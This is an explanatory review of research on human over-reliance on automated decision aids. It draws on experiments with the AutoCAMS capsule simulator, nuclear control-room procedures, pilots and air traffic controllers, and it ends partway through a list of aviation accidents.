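# Over-reliance on automated advice in process control, aviation and military command

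## What is over-reliance on automated advice, and how is it measured?

A decision aid is an automated system that gives a person an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Control rooms, cockpits, air traffic centres and military command posts all use decision aids. Over-reliance means following or trusting a decision aid more than its accuracy and the available evidence warrant. Psychologists and engineers have run experiments on over-reliance since the 1990s, mostly in simulators. Some of these experiments have also found the opposite error, in which people reject good advice.

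In a typical case from the Berlin Institute of Technology, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. A red alarm signalled each fault, and for 42 of the students an aid also displayed a diagnosis. They could check it by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and history graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The experimenters had warned them that the aid was good but not perfect, and had told them to check before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly, but its nineteenth diagnosis was wrong, and the gauges clearly contradicted it. Eighteen of the 42 students sent the repair order anyway, 11 of them after opening every gauge they needed. Of the 14 students who faced the same fault without an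 aid, 13 got it right.

### The basic terms

Those 18 students made a commission error, meaning that they acted on wrong advice. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. Complacency and automation bias tend to produce such errors. Complacency means checking an automated system too little to notice when it fails, as when a pilot stops watching the autopilot. Automation bias means relying on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The remedy that most instructions prescribe is verification, which means checking the advice against independent information before acting on it.

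An aid's accuracy is the share of cases in which its output is right (many older papers call this reliability). Calibration is how closely a person's trust in an aid matches that accuracy. The first failure is the first error a user encounters from an aid that has been right until then, which in the capsule was at the nineteenth fault. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an aid's advice even though the advice is right, or the aid is right more often than the person.

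Any one piece of advice can end in four ways:

| | The person follows it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct decision, with the aid's help | Good advice lost; a pattern of this is algorithm aversion |
| **The advice is wrong** | Commission error, or omission error if the aid missed the problem | Correct decision, in spite of the aid |

Silence counts as advice in this table, because an alarm that stays off implies that all is well. A person who therefore does nothing has followed that advice. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) use two terms from the researcher Joachim Meyer. Compliance is acting because a warning came, and reliance is not acting because none came. Undue compliance leads to commission errors, and undue reliance leads to omission errors. A person can show one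 without the other, for example by responding to every alarm but still watching the gauges closely when there is none.

### Where the concepts came from

Much of the vocabulary comes from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. They distinguish use, the operator's choice to switch automation on or off, from three kinds of failure. Misuse is over-reliance on automation. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. They attribute disuse mostly to false alarms, which become a problem when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. For example, if a fault is present at one check in a thousand, and the alarm catches it but also misfires at one check in a hundred, about ten alarms in eleven are false. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to do the rest.

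Most authors trace automation bias to Mosier and Skitka, who in 1996 described people using an aid as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", but Alberdi and colleagues trace it to a study by Mosier and others of pilots in a simulated flight. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick added that a person can make a commission error either by never looking for evidence that would contradict the aid or by finding that evidence and discounting it.

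Only discounting is a decision bias in the strict sense. Failing to look is hard to tell apart from complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey built on that overlap in 2010. Separate literatures had used complacency to describe people who monitor a machine and automation bias to describe people who take its advice. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that attention is central to both. An operator with several tasks moves attention away from whatever the automation seems to be handling. How much attention moves depends on the person, the workload and the system, above all on how consistently the system has been right. As long as the aid is right, this has no bad consequences, which encourages the operator to pay even less attention, a process that other researchers call learned carelessness. A failure that the operator notices has the opposite effect. An unnoticed failure leads to an omission error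 if the aid gave no alert, or a commission error if the aid was wrong.

The model has the advantage of not sounding like a reprimand, as the word "complacency" does. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that the word blames operators when the fault often lies in the design of the tool. Wickens and Dixon argued that people under heavy workload may know an aid is imperfect and still rely on it, to save effort for other tasks. Alberdi and colleagues distrust even the term "over-reliance", because it names a cause before anyone has established one. They worry that an organisation that has decided its operators are complacent will send them on a training course, which won't help if the problem was a cluttered display.

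### Four stages of support

Automated aids differ in how much of the work they take over. The usual scheme for classifying them, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, divides the work into the steps a person goes through: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out.

Suppose an oxygen valve in the capsule starts to leak. An aid that supports information gathering shows the oxygen tank level and flow readings, and leaves the operator to interpret them. An aid that supports analysis also gives a diagnosis of a leaking oxygen valve. An aid that supports action selection adds a list of what to do, such as holding the oxygen level by hand and ordering the repair for a leak. An aid that supports the last stage carries out these steps itself once the operator confirms, so the operator still decides, but only by clicking.

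The degree of automation is how much of this sequence the aid covers. It rises when an aid covers later stages or does more within a stage. For example, an alarm that identifies the particular danger has a higher degree of automation than a general warning light, although both belong to analysis. Manzey and colleagues built three versions of their aid with different degrees of automation. The first gave only a diagnosis, the second added a list of actions, and the third also carried out the actions after confirmation.

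### What researchers measure

The most direct way to measure over-reliance is to plant an error in the advice and count how many people follow it. Kücking, who tested 210 people on a clinical diagnostic task, measured automation bias as the rate of agreement with wrong AI recommendations. That rate includes anyone who would have reached the same wrong answer alone, as some people do when a fault is hard. Researchers can account for this by giving the same cases to an unaided group, which is why the 13 correct students out of 14 matter so much in the capsule experiment. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports the same kind of comparison in an air traffic task where participants had to spot aircraft in conflict. They made more errors with a wrong aid than with no aid, and fewer with a right one.

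Planted errors also yield little data per participant. Each person can experience a first failure only once, and it changes what they do next. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had an aid give no alert for two faults. Among participants who had never seen it miss one, 80% overlooked the first fault and 22% the second. An experimenter studying surprise therefore gets a single yes or no from each participant, and the groups are small. With the three versions of the capsule aid, 36%, 43% and 50% of users made commission errors, but these percentages represent only five, six and seven people.

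Another approach is to have people answer first, show them the advice, and let them answer again. The researcher can then count how often a right answer turned into a wrong one, and how often the reverse happened. For numerical estimates the usual index is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 120 has a weight of 0.5. The index is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate. A weight of 0.5 is too high for a bad adviser and too low for an excellent one.

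Counting switches can also miss some over-reliance, as Alberdi and colleagues describe from breast-cancer screening. Radiologists were supposed to read each X-ray image before looking at the computer's prompts, and never to withdraw a decision to recall a patient merely because the computer had marked nothing. Such a withdrawal would show up as a switch. But a reader who knows the prompts are coming may put off deciding on a doubtful case until they see whether the computer marks it. If it does not, the reader does not recall the patient, and the record contains no switch. Asking for a first answer also makes people form their own judgement, which they might not have done at work.

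Counting checks measures the behaviour more directly. Bahner and colleagues listed the readings relevant to each diagnosis and scored participants from 0 (looked at none) to 1 (looked at all). For periods when the aid was silent, they counted how many readings people opened per minute in the two minutes before a fault. Such scores need a standard for how much checking is enough, and the choice of standard can determine the finding. Manzey and colleagues kept two lists, one of every reading that would have been useful and a shorter one of those strictly necessary to settle the diagnosis. Over the session, students looked at fewer and fewer of the useful readings but still opened about 93% of the necessary ones, because they had learned which readings they could skip. Judged by the longer list alone, they would have seemed increasingly complacent.

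Clicking to open a reading also does not prove that a person took it in. In the 2008 experiment, people who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked far more than those who followed it, with average scores of 0.89 and 0.49. In the 2012 experiment, the two groups did not differ in the number of necessary checks they made, but they did differ in the time they spent on each reading. To find out what people had taken in, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), stopped the simulation at the moment of decision and asked them what they had just seen. Several could not report what the readings showed, although they had opened every necessary one and would have been classed as careful by a count of checks alone.

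Trust ratings are the easiest measure to collect. In the same experiment, participants rated the aid's trustworthiness on a ten-point scale before each block of work and at the end. Such ratings predict fairly well how often people will use a tool, but they predict errors less well. In the screening study, the computer's prompts swayed readers who also reported mistrusting it. A rating alone also cannot show whether trust is well calibrated, because nobody can say whether a seven out of ten is too high for an aid that is right 95% of the time. To measure calibration, researchers have to ask people how often they think the aid is right and compare their estimates with its actual accuracy.

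### When following wrong advice is reasonable

These measures don't establish whether the person acted unreasonably. In the capsule study, a student who accepted every diagnosis blindly would have been right 18 times in 19, or about 95% of the time, and made one commission error. Students without an aid averaged about 91% over the same period. On accuracy alone, blind acceptance was therefore slightly better than working without the aid. In general, whether it is better to follow an aid depends on its accuracy, the person's own accuracy and the consequences of each kind of mistake.

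People also lose accuracy by overruling good aids. In Rieger and Manzey's *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* (2022), participants using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, so on balance their departures from its advice reduced accuracy. A researcher who gave participants only wrong advice would have scored those same departures as good judgement.

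The difficulty of checking advice also matters. Most faults in the capsule took two to four readings to verify, but the hardest also required the student to intervene in the system and watch what happened, under time pressure and with other tasks waiting. Outside the laboratory, people may have nothing to check the advice against. For example, an officer's aid may combine sensor data that nobody else at the post can see. Some errors that appear only when people work with an aid don't come from deferring to it. Alberdi and colleagues point out that sorting through false prompts takes time and attention, so a person may search the rest of the picture less thoroughly and miss something.

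The 18 students in Berlin still count as over-reliant because they could have checked the aid's advice, which was a better option than accepting it blindly or working alone. The contradicting readings were a few clicks away, the experimenters had told the students to look at them, and the students had the training to understand them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave their participants even less reason to think the aid was superior. They told them that the aid could err and that every other instrument was 100% accurate, but many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it.

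## What do operators do when a fault-diagnosis aid is wrong?

Much of the evidence on wrong diagnoses in process control comes from one simulator, AutoCAMS, which psychologists have used in successive versions since the late 1990s. It is the space capsule simulator used in the Berlin experiments. Students can learn it in a day, but its designers built in the main demands of a real control room, where an operator watches a mostly automatic process and has to step in when something fails.

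### The AutoCAMS simulator

Five subsystems control the capsule's oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Nine faults can occur, all in the supply of oxygen or of nitrogen, which sets the cabin pressure. A valve may block, leak or stick open, a sensor may fail, or the mixer valve may break. When a fault occurs, a red alarm light comes on and a clock starts. The operator has to work out the cause and choose the matching repair order from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator holds the affected subsystem steady by hand. The light turns green if the order was right. Otherwise it stays red, and the operator must keep controlling the subsystem by hand until a correct repair takes effect.

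Some faults resemble each other, so a person needs at least two readings to check a diagnosis and, for the hardest faults, must also intervene in the system. The computer logs which readings the person opens and how long they spend on each.

The operator must also enter the carbon dioxide level once a minute and click a "communication link" icon as soon as it appears, about twice a minute at unpredictable moments. Skipping a check leaves more time for these side tasks.

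### One wrong diagnosis after 18 right ones

The 56 students in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues came for two sessions of four and a half hours. On the first day they learned to diagnose every fault by themselves, and all of them passed a test on the procedures. On the second day the experimenters randomly divided them into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid, and each of the other three used a different version of the aid.

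The experiment had five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked unaided in the first and last blocks, and the aids were available in the three between. In the first block, the groups diagnosed between 81% and 87% of the faults correctly. In the fourth, the aids gave a wrong diagnosis for an extra, seventh fault.

| | No aid | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and list of actions | Aid also carries out the actions |
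|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct diagnoses, first 18 faults** | 91% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| **Average time to the correct repair order** | longer | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
| **Wrong on the nineteenth fault** | 1 of 14 (7%) | 6 of 14 (43%) | 7 of 14 (50%) | 5 of 14 (36%) |

When the aids were right, students who had one found faults faster, kept the oxygen level within its limits for more of the time and reported a lower workload. All three aids displayed the same diagnosis, but students whose aid carried out the actions were the fastest to order a repair and spent less time checking the diagnosis.

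Over all 19 faults, the aids prevented more errors than they caused, but the two kinds of error may not be equally serious. A wrong repair order in AutoCAMS leads to some extra minutes of manual control, and the red light shows that something is still wrong. A real plant may not give such prompt feedback or allow a second attempt.

The experiment is too small to rank the three aids, since the gap between the lowest error rate (36%) and the highest (50%) is only two students. By the usual approximation, data like these are compatible with a true difference of 50 percentage points in that direction or 20 in the other. Manzey and colleagues found no difference between the aids, but this does not show that the aids were equally risky. The comparison with the unaided group is more reliable because it pools all 42 aided students. On the nineteenth fault, 18 of them made the error, compared with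 1 of the 14 unaided students. If the aids had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that wide only about one time in fifty.

Experiments with similar people doing similar work have produced rates well above and below 43%. In two earlier Berlin experiments with much the same task, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. The higher figure comes from Bahner and colleagues, who had only 24 participants. In the second experiment of 2012, the rate among students who had never seen the aid fail was 20%. The error is evidently common in this simulator, but none of these percentages is a good forecast for another control room.

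### Three routes to the same error

The students who accepted the wrong diagnosis could still diagnose faults on their own. In the last block, soon after the wrong diagnosis, the aided groups worked without the aid again and were about as accurate as in the first block. The fault that the aid misdiagnosed wasn't especially hard either, since all but one of the unaided students got it right.

Seven of the 18 had not opened all the gauges they needed, so they missed evidence that could have shown them their mistake. Students seemed to check less thoroughly when checking took more effort. Over the three blocks in which the aids were right, they made 98% of the necessary checks for faults they could diagnose from two readings, and 91% for faults that also required an intervention in the system. The students whose aid carried out the repair skipped the most steps on these harder faults, usually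 opening the readings but leaving out the interventions.

The remaining 11 students had opened every necessary gauge. They may have noticed the contradiction and decided to believe the aid anyway, or they may have looked at the gauges without taking in the readings.

Manzey and colleagues looked for an explanation in how long students spent on each gauge. While the diagnoses were correct, the students who would later miss the aid's error were as quick as those who would catch it. At the nineteenth fault, when the diagnosis was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down sharply, as people do when a number makes no sense, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. This suggested to the researchers that the students who missed it had looked at the gauges without taking in the readings, which they compared to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain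 view because their attention is elsewhere. They thought misunderstanding was an unlikely cause, because the students were well trained and the gauges clearly contradicted the diagnosis.

A short look could also mean that someone saw an odd number and dismissed it at once, so the second experiment added a test of recall. All 88 participants were engineering students using the version of the aid that carried out the actions, and half had already received one wrong diagnosis early in the session. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. After accepting or rejecting it, the students answered a questionnaire about which diagnosis the aid had displayed, which readings they had opened and how the critical readings related to each other. The researchers compared the answers with the computer's log.

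Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not made all the necessary checks. The other five had, but four of those could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of the four said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, when it was much lower. The fourth had opened two readings, according to the log, but could not recall how they related. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis, and he could give no clear reason for siding with the aid. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings.

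| How the student came to follow the wrong diagnosis | Experiment 1 (18 errors) | Experiment 2 (11 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| **Did not make all the necessary checks** | 7 | 6 |
| **Made the checks but did not take in the contradiction** | 11, together with the row below | 4 |
| **Knew of the contradiction and followed the aid anyway** | counted in the row above | 1 |

The three students who misreported the nitrogen flow said it was standard, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis had been right. They may have misread the gauge because they expected that value. Or they may have glanced at it, accepted the diagnosis and later worked out what the flow must have been when they answered the questionnaire. Questions asked after a decision cannot separate these possibilities, and three people are very few. But the recall test does count against the idea that operators see evidence contradicting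 the aid and defer to it anyway, since that happened in only one of the 11 errors.

Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every gauge they needed to check it. A rule requiring operators to open the gauges would not have prevented their errors. In the earlier Berlin experiments, however, most of the people who made the error had checked too little.

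### Tired operators who checked more

Fatigue might be expected to increase over-reliance, because a tired operator has a motive to let the aid do the work. Earlier research on process control had also found that people who had lost a night's sleep gathered less information. The Berlin researchers tested this in AutoCAMS with 32 engineering students. Each student worked two sessions a week apart, one from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and the other from 4 to 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. Half had the aid that only diagnosed faults, and half had the aid that also carried out the repair.

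The aid correctly diagnosed 36 faults over two sessions before giving a wrong diagnosis late in the second. Sixteen students had their second session during the day, and the other 16 had theirs at night. Seven of the daytime students followed the wrong diagnosis, but only one of the night-time students did. Both groups had used the aid for the same length of time, so practice cannot explain the difference.

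The students were more careful at night. They made 97% of the necessary checks, compared with 92% by day, and took about 23 seconds over each diagnosis instead of 20. But they were slower to click on the communication icon and rated the work as more of an effort. When the aid was no longer available in the last block, students who had used the more extensive version had more trouble going back to manual work at night than by day.

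The tired students may have checked more because they knew they were tired and tried to make up for it. Checking may also have helped them stay awake by giving them something to do, in which case the effect might vanish in a busy control room. The study tested students for one night, so it doesn't show that operators exhausted by a month of night shifts are safe. But the rested students had more mental capacity and used less of it on checking, which makes it hard to blame over-reliance on a lack of capacity.

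The daytime errors in this experiment also came mainly from skipped checks. The seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had made on average 62% of the checks it required, while the nine who rejected it had made them all. The seven had also checked less as the session went on, while the nine had kept up their checking. Failure to take in information that students have looked at may therefore explain many of the errors in one group and few in another, even in the same simulator.

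### Professional control-room operators

Students with a day of training may rely on a faulty aid more or less than professional operators would. Professionals know their plant, work in crews and have more to lose, which could make them less likely to follow wrong advice. But they may also have spent years with equipment that almost never fails, which could make them trust the aid more.

An early experiment with nuclear operators took place in 1991 at the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway with a full control-room simulator. Operators used an expert system that diagnosed plant disturbances. According to *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System*, they made better diagnoses with the system than without it, and they searched more directly and narrowly. A narrow search saves time if the system is right, but it gives operators fewer chances to find evidence that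 it is wrong.

More recent nuclear studies concern computerised procedures. In an emergency, a shift supervisor works through written steps, many of which involve checking a condition, such as whether a pressure is stable. A computerised procedure reads the plant's sensors, marks each condition as met or not met and displays the next step. The supervisor can overrule it, so it works as a decision aid.

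Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2018), in *Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System*, describe a pilot study in which they deliberately made such a system fail in a training simulator. The system used a green tick to show that a condition was met and a red cross to show that it was not, but some of these marks were false. Bye (2020), in *Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles*, reports that the participants, who were unlicensed operators, noticed the false crosses but not the false ticks.

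A plausible reason is that a cross interrupts the procedure and makes people ask what is wrong, whereas a tick lets them carry on. Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024), in *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms*, add that a discrepancy may be hard to detect when the system wrongly shows what operators expect. In their account, the operators always double-checked the steps themselves, whatever the system showed, but still sometimes missed the false marks. The operators seem much like the Berlin students who opened the right gauges but did not take in the readings, although nobody tested what the operators could recall.

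In a follow-up at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the crew did not miss false ticks. Bye writes that they checked everything, as the plant's rules of conduct required and its training had taught them. He also cites Kim, Jung and Kim (2014), who found that following computerised procedures closely increases the shift supervisor's workload, especially because of the confirmations the procedures require. The contrast is encouraging, but the licence, the training and the plant's rules are among its possible causes, and Bye gives no error counts for either group.

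Licensed crews also rejected misleading advice in an older observational study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Emilie Roth and John O'Hara watched crews from the Swiss nuclear plant at Beznau train on a new computerised procedure system. Their report, *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces* (2002), describes three cases of misleading advice.

- In a simulated steam-line break, the procedure would not let the crew stop the emergency injection of water, because a certain reading had to be "stable or increasing". The reading was falling slightly, but only because the plant was cooling down. After two passes through the same loop of steps, the crew consulted other displays, agreed that stopping was safe and stopped.
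- In a small leak of reactor coolant, the system advised the crew to cool the reactor faster. The limit was 55 degrees an hour, and the average over the past hour was within it. The board operators saw from a graph that the rate over a shorter period was already above 60 degrees an hour, and the crew decided against the advice.
- In another small leak, a failed sensor led the system to send the crew to a procedure for a reactor that was still generating nuclear power. The supervisor went along at first. When the next steps called for an emergency injection of boron, which slows the nuclear reaction, the crew realised that they were in the wrong procedure and left it.

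In these crews, the board operators watched alarms and graphs independently while the supervisor followed the procedure, and could form their own view. The student in Berlin, working alone, lacked this safeguard. In the cooling case, the board operators were the ones who objected.

However, the observations cannot give an error rate, because Roth and O'Hara collected no formal data. The crews were also new to the system and may have been more wary of it than they would be after it had worked well for years. The three successes are not the whole record even for this training programme, because the instructor told the NRC observers that other crews had met the same cooling problem and followed the advice, which in his opinion was wrong.

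Four French N4 reactors have had partly automated procedures since the late 1990s. Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2000 account by Tasset and Labarthe in which operators seemed to over-rely on the system, accepting its recommendations when in doubt. But in a 1998 incident at one of these reactors, Civaux 1, the operators tried to improve on the procedure by taking actions it did not call for, and lost time because they then had to work outside the system.

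In one simulator study that Fernandes and colleagues summarise, Massaiu and Holmgren watched crews handle complex emergencies and found that 67% of their deliberate departures from procedure had positive consequences. That is a good argument for leaving experienced operators free to overrule the system, although about a third of the departures did not help.

### When the gauges may be wrong too

In the Berlin experiments, the gauges always showed which diagnosis was right. Operators of a real plant cannot count on that. When an aid and a gauge disagree, the gauge may be the faulty one, and an operator who trusts it will reject good advice. If both draw on the same broken sensor, they will agree and both be wrong.

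NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) illustrates the problem using a tank with one pipe in and one pipe out. The plant measures the level and the outflow, and a computer calculates the inflow from them. If the level sensor drifts upwards, the calculated inflow rises too. The operator sees the level rising and more water flowing in than out, so the readings agree, although the real level has not changed. If the inflow pipe had its own sensor, the display would show a rising level with equal flows in and out, a contradiction that points to an instrument fault.

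Reising and Sanderson had 44 college students run a simulated pasteurising plant and distinguish process failures from sensor failures. In three of the four combinations of display and sensors, the students diagnosed fewer than half of the failures correctly. They did best with a graphical display that showed how the readings related, when each of those readings had its own sensor. They did worst with the same display and fewer sensors. Checking an aid against a second reading is therefore of little use if both readings come from the same source.

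Professional crews have ways to tell which instruments to believe. The NRC report summarises a 2019 Halden study in which two nuclear crews each worked through four simulated accidents with missing or false readings, and one with sound instruments. The crews detected the bad readings in most of the accidents. Typically one person pointed out a suspicious value to the whole crew, who checked it against other instruments. Sometimes the crew did something with a known effect, such as opening a valve, and saw that the reading did not change.

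These tests took time, and the bad readings caused confusion and led crews into wrong procedures. Crews that missed a bad reading had been concentrating on the details of their procedure or on parts of the accident that did not depend on the failed instrument.

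## Do pilots and air traffic controllers follow wrong advice?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran the best-known flight experiment on automation bias with 80 undergraduates. They told the students that their instruments were always right, whereas an operator in a real plant may have good reason to doubt a gauge. Half of the students also had a decision aid that could be wrong.

### Students at a simulated flight task

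*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this and four further studies, describes the task. Each student flew eight simulated flights, each lasting just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. The aid announced these events and told the students which button to press.

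The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and for another six it gave a directive that the map or the gauges contradicted.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **88 events that the aid handled correctly** | 94% right | 82% right |
| **Six events that the aid did not announce** | 41% missed | 3% missed |
| **Six false directives** | 65% followed | no directives to follow |
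| **All 100 events** | 89% right | 84% right |

Students without the aid faced the same six events on the same screen and missed almost none, so neither difficulty nor boredom explains the 41% miss rate among those with it. Skitka scored both groups leniently on these events, counting any button press as a sign that the student had noticed. The students with the aid had apparently stopped watching the gauges closely and were waiting for it to announce events.

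There is no such direct comparison for the 65%. However, the unaided group's totals imply that it made almost no mistakes on those six events, so the false directives probably caused nearly all of the aided students' errors there.

A student who did only what the aid recommended would have scored 88 out of 100. The aided students averaged 88.7, although they also had perfect instruments. They coped with five or six of the aid's 12 mistakes, but failed to respond correctly to about five events that it had handled correctly. They still scored five points higher than the students who worked alone. The aid didn't free much attention for other work, as both groups tracked the target about equally well and found the task equally difficult.

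The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated it. It announced 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought it was wrong more often tended to make fewer errors, but this may be because catching its mistakes had raised their estimates of how often it was wrong.

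All but one of the aided students followed at least one false directive, and nearly a quarter followed all six. This is surprising given that in the Berlin experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the omission rate fell sharply after a single missed alert. Feedback may explain some of the difference. The alarm light in AutoCAMS stays red, but a neglected gauge in the flight task returned to a safe value after ten seconds, so a student could miss an event and never find out.

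### Does a second crew member help?

Airliners have two pilots, and one might catch what the other misses. Skitka tested this with another 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

The second person made no measurable difference. On average, the participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six false directives.

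Skitka tried other remedies in the same experiment. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every directive, which had no measurable effect. Each participant also received one of three kinds of training. Those who were told that they could check the directives followed an average of 3.84 of the six false ones. Those who were told that they must check them followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who were told that they must check and were also taught about omission and commission errors followed 2.59. This was a real improvement, but they still followed 43% of the false directives and missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

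The pairs were not much like an airline crew. Both students were responsible for watching the same instruments, which makes it easy for each to leave the job to the other, and one of them was also busy with the arithmetic. At Beznau, by contrast, the board operators and the supervisor watched different things. A companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center found automation bias in crews of two professional pilots, but did not compare them with pilots working alone.

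### Professional pilots and a false fire warning

Professional pilots have far more practice than students, and they could lose their licences for a mistake. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which display flight data on computer screens. The pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, designed to include opportunities for both omission and commission errors. In one case, the alerting system reported an engine fire that did not exist.

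Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots that they could look at five other indicators of an engine fire. According to the trade publication Aviation Today, nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway.

By their own standard, the pilots made a mistake in shutting down the engine. On a questionnaire after the flight, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Shutting down an engine that may be burning is still defensible, because an airliner can fly with one engine shut down, and an uncontrolled fire can destroy it.

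Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected but that had not been there. Like the Berlin students who misreported the nitrogen flow, the pilots may have believed at the time that they saw the cues, or they may have filled them in afterwards. Either way, when investigators interview crews about an incident, a pilot's sincere account of having checked is weak evidence that the check took place.

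Nearly everyone in the fire test made the error, so the test cannot show what distinguishes pilots who resist such a message. It also does not show how many would have shut down an engine without an automated warning. Aviation Today mentions a separate study that offers a rough comparison. In it, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's condition.

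Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some of the pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and it may just mean that careful pilots also tend to feel accountable. The study is a poor argument for holding crews to account more strictly, because the researchers' attempt to impose accountability did not work.

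### Wrong advice about ice

Pilots can check for other signs of an engine fire. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) explains that ice is harder to judge, because pilots find it difficult to sense how it changes an aircraft's performance and handling. They can see how thick the ice is on a wing edge or a probe, but thickness is an unreliable guide to its effect. After an airliner crashed in icing conditions near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994, investigators worked out the cause from 96 measurements logged by its flight recorder. The crew had none of that information in time to prevent the accident.

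Bragg and colleagues were developing a system to estimate the effect of ice from the way the aircraft was flying. The estimate could be wrong because other conditions can have similar effects. In their simulations, for example, the downdraught in a long atmospheric wave reduced the aircraft's performance much as ice does.

Nadine Sarter, who worked on the project, studied how pilots would cope with such errors. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that identified the icing condition, and nine had a command display that showed them how to respond.

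During an approach, the aircraft is low and slow, so the pilot has little time to think and may not have enough height to recover from a stall. Ice can stall either the wing or the tailplane, and the two require nearly opposite responses. If the wing stalls, the pilot should lower the nose and add power. If the tailplane stalls, the nose drops by itself and the pilot has to pull back. The pilot may feel the difference, since a wing stall tends to shake the whole airframe and a tailplane stall mainly the control column. A pilot whose automated aid identified the wrong surface might therefore notice the mismatch, but would have only moments to weigh it against a clear message on the screen.

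Pilots using either display handled the ice better than pilots without an aid when the information was correct, but worse when it was incorrect. Incorrect information reduced performance especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

Both differences make sense. A pilot with a status display still has to work out the response, and may notice while doing so that the diagnosis is wrong. In unfamiliar conditions, pilots have less knowledge of their own to check the aid against. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfect. However, each group had only nine pilots, and Manzey and colleagues found no such difference between their three aids. Pooled results from many experiments are a better guide to the effect of the degree of automation.

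### Controllers with conflict-detection aids

Air traffic controllers have to notice conflicts, which occur when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. In *Automated decision aids in future air traffic management*, Metzger (2001) ran three simulations with professional controllers to see how a conflict-detection aid would affect them. She simulated a proposed system called Free Flight, in which controllers would monitor traffic and step in during emergencies rather than actively direct it.

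The aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload while it was reliable, but when it became unreliable, they performed worse than they did without it. These professionals showed the same pattern as the students in Loft's air traffic task.

Metzger also recorded the controllers' eye movements and found that where they were looking could at least partly explain why performance suffered when the aid failed. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention. The problem differs from that of a pilot who sees a fire message and obeys it, because a controller who has not looked at two converging aircraft has no independent basis for doubting the aid when it gives no warning.

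Free Flight probably made this worse. Controllers have difficulty stepping in when they have only been monitoring, which is why the aids were proposed. When an aid failed, the controllers were still only monitoring, but without its help.

### Accidents as evidence

Nobody in these simulators was in danger, so writers on over-reliance often turn to real accidents. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use incidents involving Boeing and Airbus aircraft as one of their three case studies. Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014), in *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, name four accidents that they think show telltale signs of crews losing touch with automated systems. The four are rather different from one another:

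- On Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in 2013, the pilots expected the autothrottle to maintain their speed, but it was in a mode that did not. They noticed too late that the aircraft was too slow. This fits the definition of complacency well.
- On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not respond effectively to a stall warning that was right.
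- On Colgan Air Flight 3407, also in 2009, the crew let the speed fall too far. When a correct stall warning came, the captain pulled the nose up instead of lowering it.
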